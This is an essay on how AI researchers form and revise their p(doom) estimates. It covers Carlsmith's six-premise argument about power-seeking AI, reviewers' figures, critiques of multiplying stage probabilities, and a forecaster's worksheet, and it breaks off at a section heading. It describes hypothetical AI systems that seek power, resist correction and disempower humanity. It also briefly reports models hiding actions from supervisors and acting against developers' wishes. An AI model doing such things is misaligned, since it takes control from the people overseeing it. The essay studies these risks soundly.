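# How AI researchers form their estimates of the probability of doom, and how little those estimates move

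## What a probability of doom states

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The "p" comes from the notation of probability theory. "Doom" can mean anything from human extinction to a future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs. A p(doom) is one person's estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, usually given as a percentage. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) define it as a subjective probability and add that no standard method exists for calculating one.

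The term started in the late 2000s as an in-joke among the "rationalists", an online community with a long-standing interest in probability and AI. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, it became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. By September 2026 general news outlets were explaining it to their readers. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) did so for Axios after researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. The article describes two broad fears: that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or lose control of it. Both mostly concern future systems that outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work ("powerful AI" from here on).

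### A probability for something that can happen only once

A p(doom) measures how strongly someone believes that doom will happen. An insurer can base a driver's 5 percent chance of an accident on the records of thousands of similar drivers, but nobody has records of civilizations that built machines smarter than themselves. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. The coin has already landed, so "50 percent heads" describes the person's uncertainty about which side is up.

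*Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definition of a degree of belief in terms of bets. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if doom happens. Betting on the end of the world is awkward because the winner couldn't collect, so the usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

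Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, and they object that a one-off event has no such set. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply this objection to AI forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Defenders of p(doom) can accept this and reply that they are reporting a degree of belief, which has to fit with their other beliefs and respond to evidence but need not match any frequency.

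### The outcome, the deadline and the conditions

The statement "My p(doom) is 10 percent" leaves out most of what a listener would need to agree or disagree with it. The speaker has in mind an outcome, a date by which it would have to happen, and assumptions about what people do in the meantime, but often mentions none of them.

The narrowest outcome is extinction, where everyone dies. A catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie use the word, affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. In an AI takeover, AI systems govern the world without sharing human values, with or without killing anyone. Permanent disempowerment is broader, since humanity could also lose control of its future gradually, by handing over one decision after another. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other loss from which humanity never recovers.

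These differences are large enough to make people seem to agree when they don't, or disagree when they do. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can state the same p(doom) while one is picturing everybody's death and the other a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and most people live well. A reader's comment under King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines the opposite case, in which two people both think disempowerment very likely and don't worry much about extinction. One says 90 percent, the other says 5 percent, and each concludes that the other holds a wildly different view of AI.

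*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives some idea of the size of the effect. It uses different sets of historical precedents as starting points for a forecast. Depending on the precedents and how one combines them, the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a spread that lends decent support to the frequentist's complaint. The chance of AI gaining control of the resources humans now hold ranges from 5 to 60 percent. The averages are roughly 0.03 to 4 percent for extinction and 16 to 26 percent for control, so even the closest averages for the two outcomes differ by a factor of four.

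Deadlines vary just as much. King lists definitions of p(doom) that cover anything from the next 5–10 years to the next 80–200, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI *ever* kills us. A later deadline can't lower the probability. Someone who gives 5 percent for both 2035 and 2100 is making the strong claim that all the danger comes before 2035.

Then there are the conditions. Many people state the chance of doom *if* someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. To turn such a figure into a plain forecast, one has to multiply it by the chance that the condition comes true:

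p(AI causes doom) = p(someone builds powerful AI) × p(doom, given that someone builds it)

A person who considers superintelligence deadly but almost impossible to build this century could honestly say 90 percent, assuming it is built, or 1 percent, after accounting for how unlikely that is. Estimates also differ in what they assume about the human response. Some people give the risk if nobody acts to reduce it, and others give the risk that remains after the precautions they expect. The second group can give a low number because they expect governments to intervene, and a listener may well take that number as a reason for governments not to intervene.

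An invented forecaster, Ruth, shows how far these choices go. She believes the following:

- There is an 80 percent chance that someone builds powerful AI before 2100. Without it, she sees no danger from AI.
- If someone builds it, there is a 75 percent chance that the builders make a serious effort to control it. Even then, humanity has a 5 percent chance of permanently losing control of its future before 2100.
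- If the builders make no such effort, the chance of losing control is 25 percent.
- One loss of control in four ends with everyone dead, and AI wipes out humanity in no other way.

Given powerful AI, Ruth's chance of a loss of control is 0.75 × 5 percent plus 0.25 × 25 percent, which makes 10 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that anyone builds it gives 8 percent, and a quarter of that is 2 percent. So her answer depends on the question:

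| Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2100 | none | 2% |
| Humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI, with or without survivors | 2100 | none | 8% |
| Humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI, with or without survivors | 2100 | someone builds powerful AI and makes no serious effort to control it | 25% |

A journalist might call Ruth a skeptic after hearing the 2 percent, or alarmed after hearing the 25 percent. If she gave the two answers in interviews a year apart, she would seem to have become much more worried, even though her views had not changed.

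*Against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a blog post replying to a book that argues superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, gives a p(doom) of 2.6 percent. That figure covers only misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, killing or disempowering everyone. The post gives a separate figure of about 8 percent for AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Someone with the same beliefs who counted both as doom, and assumed no overlap, would report more than 10 percent.

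### Odds and evidence

Percentages are a poor scale for tracking changes of mind, and odds are a better one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. The reason to bother with them is that evidence acts on odds by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if doom is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if doom is not coming)

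Suppose an AI company reports that its newest model hid its actions from its supervisors during a safety test. A forecaster thinks there was a 60 percent chance of such a report in a world heading for doom and a 20 percent chance in a world that is not. The report is three times as likely in the doomed world, so the forecaster should triple the odds of doom. If the forecaster started with a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the new odds are 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent.

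Two other people read the same report and also consider it three times as likely in a doomed world. One starts at 1 percent and ends at about 3 percent. The other starts at 90 percent and ends at about 96 percent. All three have responded to the evidence equally strongly, though one moved by 15 percentage points and another by only 2. Comparing people's shifts in percentage points can therefore be misleading, because a small move near either end of the scale can reflect a good deal of persuasion.

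A forecaster can also leave an estimate unchanged without being stubborn. Someone who thinks reports like this are about equally likely whether or not doom is coming would put the ratio near 1, and multiplying by that ratio barely changes the odds. But if p(doom) is exactly zero, no evidence short of the event could ever raise it, because zero odds stay at zero whatever multiplies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that some philosophers add a rule to the basic laws of probability that everything possible must be given at least some probability. One motive for the rule is to avoid estimates that evidence can't change.

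### Why nobody can check a single estimate

Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, which means that the events they give a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-run questions about politics and world events. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance, the number is useful because the same person has given many other events a 17 percent chance, and roughly 17 percent of those happened.

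A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated; that takes a long series of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 30 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given the actual outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 70 percent. That favors the first forecaster by a factor of 95/70, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. If the catastrophe is extinction and it does happen, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

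Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record on other questions can make up for the lack of a record on doom. In their thought experiment about rare events, one forecaster always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, one would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring formula, and around a trillion under another.

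This argument is strong when the dispute is between 1 percent and one in a million, but weaker when it is between 5 percent and 50 percent, because a few dozen questions are enough to show that a person habitually says 50 percent about things that happen 5 percent of the time. It is still uncertain whether good calibration on elections and ceasefires carries over to a question about machines that do not exist yet.

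### Two numbers in one head

A person can also hold two different p(doom)s at once without contradiction. One, often called the inside view, is the estimate they reach by working through the arguments themselves. The other, the all-things-considered estimate, also gives weight to what other people think and to the chance that their own reasoning is wrong.

An engineer's own reasoning might lead her to a 60 percent probability of doom. She then learns that colleagues she respects, who know all the same arguments, average 10 percent. If she weights their judgment and her own equally, her estimate becomes 35 percent. She may still find her argument convincing and be unable to say where it fails, but she has lowered her estimate because people as careful as she is were not convinced. Most of us similarly adopt weather forecasters' probabilities without any reasoning of our own.

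Allowing for one's own errors can raise an estimate as well as lower it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, argues that the chance of error in a risk assessment has to count as part of the risk, and that for unlikely but enormous dangers it often makes up most of the risk. If a calculation puts a danger at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is badly wrong, most of the risk may well lie in that 1 percent.

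King gives the confusion between the two kinds of estimate as one reason to drop the term p(doom). The confusion is a particular problem when averaging many people's answers, because averaging works best when errors are independent, and people who have already adjusted their estimates toward one another's no longer make independent errors. New arguments or experiments can change both kinds of estimate, but if several prominent researchers announced that they had become more worried, that would be a reason to raise only the all-things-considered estimate.

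### The range of published figures

Published p(doom)s cover practically the whole scale, from zero or below 0.01 percent to above 99 percent. Of the twelve well-known people Grey and Segerie list, seven fall between 10 and 50 percent, three are higher and two are lower. The estimates in such lists are hard to compare because, as Grey and Segerie warn, many of the people gave no time frame, and "doom" means extinction in one row and permanent disempowerment in another. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, comes with a similar caution about direct comparison. Ruth could appear in such a list at 2, 8 or 25 percent. But wording alone can't explain a gap between 0.01 and 99 percent, and people at the extremes clearly disagree about what will happen.

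Some people who give these numbers have little confidence in them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who states such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner quotes this remark right after Hinton's own estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Even a guess has a basis and can change, so we can still ask where any p(doom) came from and what would change it.

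## Joe Carlsmith's estimate: multiplying six probabilities

Most people who state a p(doom) publish only the number. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, also published his arithmetic. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the danger into six claims, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get about 5 percent by 2070. Readers who disagree can put their own numbers on the same six claims, and several dozen people have done so.

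### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over it. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

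Carlsmith argues that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. If its goals are not quite what its builders intended, it therefore has a reason to gain power and resist correction. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

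Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| *Timing:* by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| *Incentives:* there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| *Alignment difficulty:* it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
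| *Damage:* some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| *Disempowerment:* the problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| *Catastrophe:* this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put more work into some of the six probabilities than others. The timing figure of 65 percent comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. If a reader is sure that APS systems will arrive by 2070, the other five numbers multiply to about 8 percent. Carlsmith also admits he thought little about the last premise.

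Most of the argument is about the premises in the middle of the table. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith worries that machine learning selects systems for measurable performance, while builders don't directly control or understand the systems' goals. But he also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems. He gives the damage premise 65 percent because he expects some developers to be much less careful than others, and the careful ones to feel pressure to keep up, though he also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He goes back down to 40 percent for disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of the world.

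### How easily the total moves

Add ten percentage points to every premise, stopping at 100 percent for the last, and the product becomes

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7 percent.

Subtracting ten points from each probability lowers the total to 1.6 percent. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like "strong incentives to build" is 80 percent or 90, yet the total is about eight times higher with every probability raised ten points than with every one lowered ten points. The same change has a larger effect on a low probability than on a high one. Adding ten points to alignment difficulty raises the total by a quarter, while adding ten to incentives raises it by an eighth.

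Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high guesses and got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He reports in a footnote that even his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now above 10 percent. He gave no reasons and no new probabilities for the premises. He has since written an essay on when people should be able to foresee such changes of mind. One clue to the rise is in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. In his replies there, Carlsmith mentions that he has been thinking about changing the disempowerment premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage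 from AI may be closer to losing control altogether than he had allowed. That change alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since with the other five probabilities unchanged, disempowerment would have to go from 40 percent to about 78 percent to bring the total to 10 percent. Slightly raising all six probabilities would also bring the total to 10 percent.

### Other people's numbers for the same premises

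Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, the last added in 2023. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, and half are 2 percent or lower. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters nearly the same questions, also with Open Philanthropy's funding.

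Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a figure for every premise. These nine include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and an anonymous software engineer from an AI research team. The table shows their answers, with the superforecasters' medians at the bottom.

| | Timing | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
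|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
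| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to a total about 108 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5 in that gap, disempowerment for 3.2, timing for 2.6, and the other three premises together for another 2.6. Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had answered 40 percent to both, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7 percent.

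The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for timing, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42 percent, and his estimates to 21 percent. But they were far more optimistic about the rest of the chain, from dangerous systems to existential catastrophe, where their medians multiply to half a percent and his estimates to 25 percent. They expected people to build hard-to-control AI but keep it under control anyway, or at least repair the damage it did. Carlsmith moved his overall estimate only somewhat toward theirs, mainly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

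The philosopher David Wallace, who isn't in the table because he gave no figure for the last premise, put the overall risk at 2 percent. His estimate was low mainly because he gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. Assuming that someone can, his other answers imply about a 17 percent chance that humanity loses power for good, about twice Carlsmith's figure on the same assumption.

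Apart from timing, people mostly disagree about whether AI with the wrong goals will be hard to avoid and whether humans could recover from the first disasters. Aschenbrenner thought recovery would be fairly easy because of many rival AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power. Soares expects society to fail to act on its warnings. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, after which he did not expect governments even to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters, had set nuclear power back badly. He also thinks that an AI system that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and threats of war. Soares granted that such a disaster might change minds, but he doubts it will happen, because an AI able to do that much harm could probably kill everyone.

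These answers aren't fully independent of Carlsmith's. The reviewers had read his numbers before giving theirs, and four of the twelve gave the same 80 percent for incentives. Aschenbrenner's figures for alignment difficulty and damage also match Carlsmith's. The reviewers may simply have agreed with him, but people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah avoided this problem by estimating the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent, and that he later thought 4 percent was closer because he had set the damage premise too low. That is close to Carlsmith's 5 percent, but one person's answer can't show how much the others were anchored.

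### The multiple-stage fallacy

The six numbers in Kokotajlo's row multiply to 44 percent, but he stated 65 percent. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explains that his real view is more pessimistic than the product, partly because of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would need to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or roughly 2 percent overall. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people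 thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should go up. Yudkowsky's complaint is that Silver seems to have judged the later stages by what he knew at the start.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose advanced AI will be either hard or easy to control, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. Each of two bad events has a 90 percent chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Overall, each event has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the two chances gives 25 percent. But once one event has happened, AI is very probably hard to control, so the chance of the other rises to 82 percent. The correct probability of both is therefore 50 percent times 82 percent, or 41 percent.

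Carlsmith avoided the crude version of the mistake, because he asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. The criticism is that he adjusted too little for those earlier premises. Soares adds that a person who wants to look reasonably unsure about every step will give numbers around a half, so the total will depend mainly on how many steps there are. Six such steps give about 1.6 percent, and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from choosing numbers in this way.

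There is some evidence that splitting an argument into more steps lowers people's estimates. Soares got 77 percent with a three-step version of the argument and 69 percent with all six steps. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4 percent, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downward, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. But an effect the size of Soares's 8-point drop is far too small to explain the disagreement between him and Carlsmith, whose estimates are more than 70 percentage points apart.

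Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. In the report he warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that extra premises tend to lower the total. He also calls the product of his six probabilities a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if someone released a dangerous system by accident. As a check he wrote a three-premise version with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also comes to about 5 percent. This check is weak because he had already spent months with the six premises and deliberately made the two versions agree.

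His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to multiply there would give a silly answer. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the subject requires, and if something like Trump's skill as a campaigner links several steps, it should be a separate premise. He regards three steps as close to the minimum for AI doom: AI arrives, controlling it is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve that problem. Yudkowsky, by contrast, ends *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by saying that he has never reasoned this way and advising others not to.

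### Counting the other way

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's choice to break catastrophe into steps, since one could just as well list what humanity needs to survive. Soares supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research community that takes the danger seriously. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a p(doom) of 77.5 percent. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that giving each condition a moderate-sounding probability can make either outcome look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that the argument depends nearly entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions. A research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy problem.

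Lifland similarly argues, in his *review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith's framing biases people toward low estimates because it treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe. He would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. A world that has got through to 2070 may not be in such a state.

People can also make doom look too likely by listing ways it could happen. According to the "support theory" that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge an event's probability from its description, and usually give a more detailed description a higher probability. For example, people asked how likely someone is to die of natural causes typically give a lower figure than the total they give when asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. This is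 called the unpacking effect, and it happens because each named cause brings to mind examples that the general phrase did not.

The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same worry to arguments that offer many routes to one outcome. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive ways for AI to destroy humanity, each with a true probability of 1 percent, for a total of 10 percent. Someone who can't tell 1 percent from 3 percent and assigns 3 percent to each will get a total of 30 percent.

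People don't reliably underestimate the probability of a chain of events. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) cites a familiar finding that people often overestimate it because they fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events. Ten independent steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success will all succeed only about 35 percent of the time, though the odds sound much better. An estimate can therefore be too high or too low whether or not the question is split into parts. It is sensible to make the estimate in several ways and to be suspicious when the answers differ.

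### Averaging over uncertain premises

Carlsmith used a single number for each premise. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a prize competition on AI forecasts, Bates argued that the uncertainty around those numbers changes the conclusion. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, using a version of Carlsmith's premises without the 2070 deadline. Ordinary ways of summarizing their answers gave a risk between 10 and 50 percent. Bates's preferred method gave 1.6 percent, and Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

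If we don't know how likely each step is, there is a good chance that at least one of them is very unlikely, which is enough to make the product small. Most combinations of plausible values therefore give a low risk, though a minority give a high one.

That much is correct, but it doesn't make 1.6 percent the right p(doom). If we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 1 percent or one where it is 40 percent, the two ends of Carlsmith's sensitivity test, our overall chance of doom is the plain average, 20.5 percent. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, and here that would give 7.6 percent. One commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* asked whether any meaning of probability justifies averaging over possible worlds this way. Another replied that the geometric mean has decent support for combining forecasts from different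 people. That seems right, but combining forecasts is a different problem. Someone who is unsure which world she lives in, and wants to know her chance of dying in it, needs the plain average.

Critics also pointed out that Bates took the six-step structure for granted. If there are other routes to disaster, or if one hidden fact makes several steps likely at once, the risk is higher. Bates accepted that the result holds only if AI risk resembles a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads. Carlsmith had also tried drawing the probabilities of his premises at random from ranges, and had noted that this misses some of the connections between the premises. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, found a related problem in a different model, where doom requires several layers of protection to fail. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should put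 the probability of doom higher than they would by treating each layer as a separate coin toss, because of how the layers depend on one another.

The survey supports Carlsmith's method in one respect. Respondents also gave an overall probability of catastrophe, and it roughly matched the product of the probabilities they gave for the steps. If long chains badly distorted people's judgment, we would expect the two figures to differ. However, people who answer both questions in one sitting may adjust their answers to match.

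### Where the 5 percent came from

Carlsmith probably arrived at 5 percent partly by multiplying and partly by choosing premises to fit a feeling that the risk was about that high. The steps clearly influenced Garfinkel's estimate, because the total surprised him and he reported it anyway. Kokotajlo, however, rejected the product of his own probabilities.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises only loosely determine his estimate. He had two general doubts about the argument. Detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He says he tried to "hazily incorporate" such doubts into the probabilities. So his 40 percent for alignment difficulty reflects some allowance for his being wrong about the whole picture, as well as his judgment about alignment, and nobody can tell how large that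 allowance is. He would also add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

Carlsmith makes only modest claims for the number itself. He published it because he thinks a rough probability is easier to argue with than a phrase like "significant risk", and he says his main point is that the danger is disturbingly large. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government owes people an explanation before it restricts them because of a contested belief. Carlsmith's report does at least provide an explanation, and critics can point to the step they think fails. But each of the six probabilities is still a personal judgment, so their product is too.

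The premises are more useful as a guide to what would change Carlsmith's mind. He writes that if he learned that one of them was false, he would be a *lot* less worried, at least about the next half-century. But without new figures for the six premises, a reader can't tell whether his estimate rose above 10 percent because he had come to expect APS systems sooner, lost confidence in human control of them, or decided that his original method had given too low an answer.

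## Weighing one's own view against other people's: Geoffrey Hinton and a published worksheet

Carlsmith factored his doubts about his own judgment into his six probabilities. Other people handle such doubts in a separate last step, called deference, in which they move the estimate they reached on their own toward what others think. The size of that move can affect the final estimate more than all their earlier reasoning.

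### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton described weighing his own view against other people's in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in a recording dated 27 June 2024. He put the existential risk at "more than 50%" but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He thought a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%".

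Hinton didn't say whose opinions he had counted or how heavily. If he took an ordinary weighted average, his own view must have had less than 40 percent of the weight to bring an estimate above 50 percent down to 20, even if everyone else put the risk at zero. If the others averaged 5 percent, his own view must have had less than a third of the weight to reach 20 percent, and less than a ninth to reach 10. He probably never did a calculation like this, given his remark to CNN that such numbers are wild guesses.

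Reporters usually repeat only the lower range, 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it as Hinton's chance of human extinction, next to figures from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades and presents it as a sign of growing alarm, though he had given METR the same range six months earlier. In 2025 TechSpot reported it as the chance of AI taking control away from humans. Since the range stays the same while the outcome changes, it is probably better read as a general level of worry than as an answer to a precise question. Campaigners can instead quote only the higher figure. A video's source list, *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are*, includes his "more than 50%" without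 the adjustment that followed.

### A worksheet with every step shown

Liam Robins, an amateur forecaster who was studying mathematics at George Washington University when he began, has published the steps that Hinton left out, so anyone can check how he got his numbers. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) estimates the probability of doom at 42.22 percent based on his own reasoning and 17.42 percent all things considered. A year earlier, the two figures were 37.5 and 3.38 percent. Robins is not an AI researcher, and his numbers carry no special authority.

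He starts from the "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims that the podcaster Liron Shapira compiled. People who don't expect doom have to accept at least one of them. Robins merged two of the claims and gave no number to another, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning. These are his probabilities for the rest:

| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
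| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will notice a hostile AI and stop it | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is a solvable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Once it is solved, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
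| A hostile AI will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| *Own-reasoning estimate* | 30.6% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| *All-things-considered estimate* | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The worksheet has two columns for June 2025, and the earlier post has two titles, because Robins revised his estimate that month. Robins (2025) published the first set of numbers on 12 June in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has that figure in its title and address. He then read an Anthropic paper about models acting against their developers' wishes. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate with Shapira, he explains that the paper led him to lower his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40 to 15 percent. He updated the version on his own blog to 3.38 percent on 23 June.

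The percentages don't simply multiply, because the worksheet contains two routes to doom. The following arithmetic reproduces the August 2026 result. Superintelligence arrives with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05 percent. If it does, the chance that it is dangerous, bent on conquest and impossible to align is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 50.49 percent. People then fail to stop it, and it doesn't spare them, with probability 0.70 × 0.99, or 69.3 percent. In the remaining 49.51 percent of cases no hostile AI appears, but there is still a 20 percent chance that peace doesn't follow. Altogether:

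0.9405 × (0.5049 × 0.693 + 0.4951 × 0.20) = 42.22 percent

About 9 of the 42 points come from the route without a hostile AI. That part depends on the 80 percent he gave for peace, a figure that Robins said in 2025 came from "nothing but vibes". If he had raised it to 90 percent, the estimate from his own reasoning would not have increased that year.

Three changes produced that net increase. Taken one at a time, expecting human-level AI sooner adds 4.4 points, and so does doubting that intelligence brings goodness. Robins had seen models get smarter and still take actions that they described as wrong, such as hacking into databases, though he calls this evidence fairly weak. Greater confidence that people will stop a hostile AI subtracts 3.5 points. He had feared a sudden jump from harmless to lethal systems, but there had instead been several smaller incidents, and companies and officials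 had responded to them.

### From 3.38 to 17.42 percent

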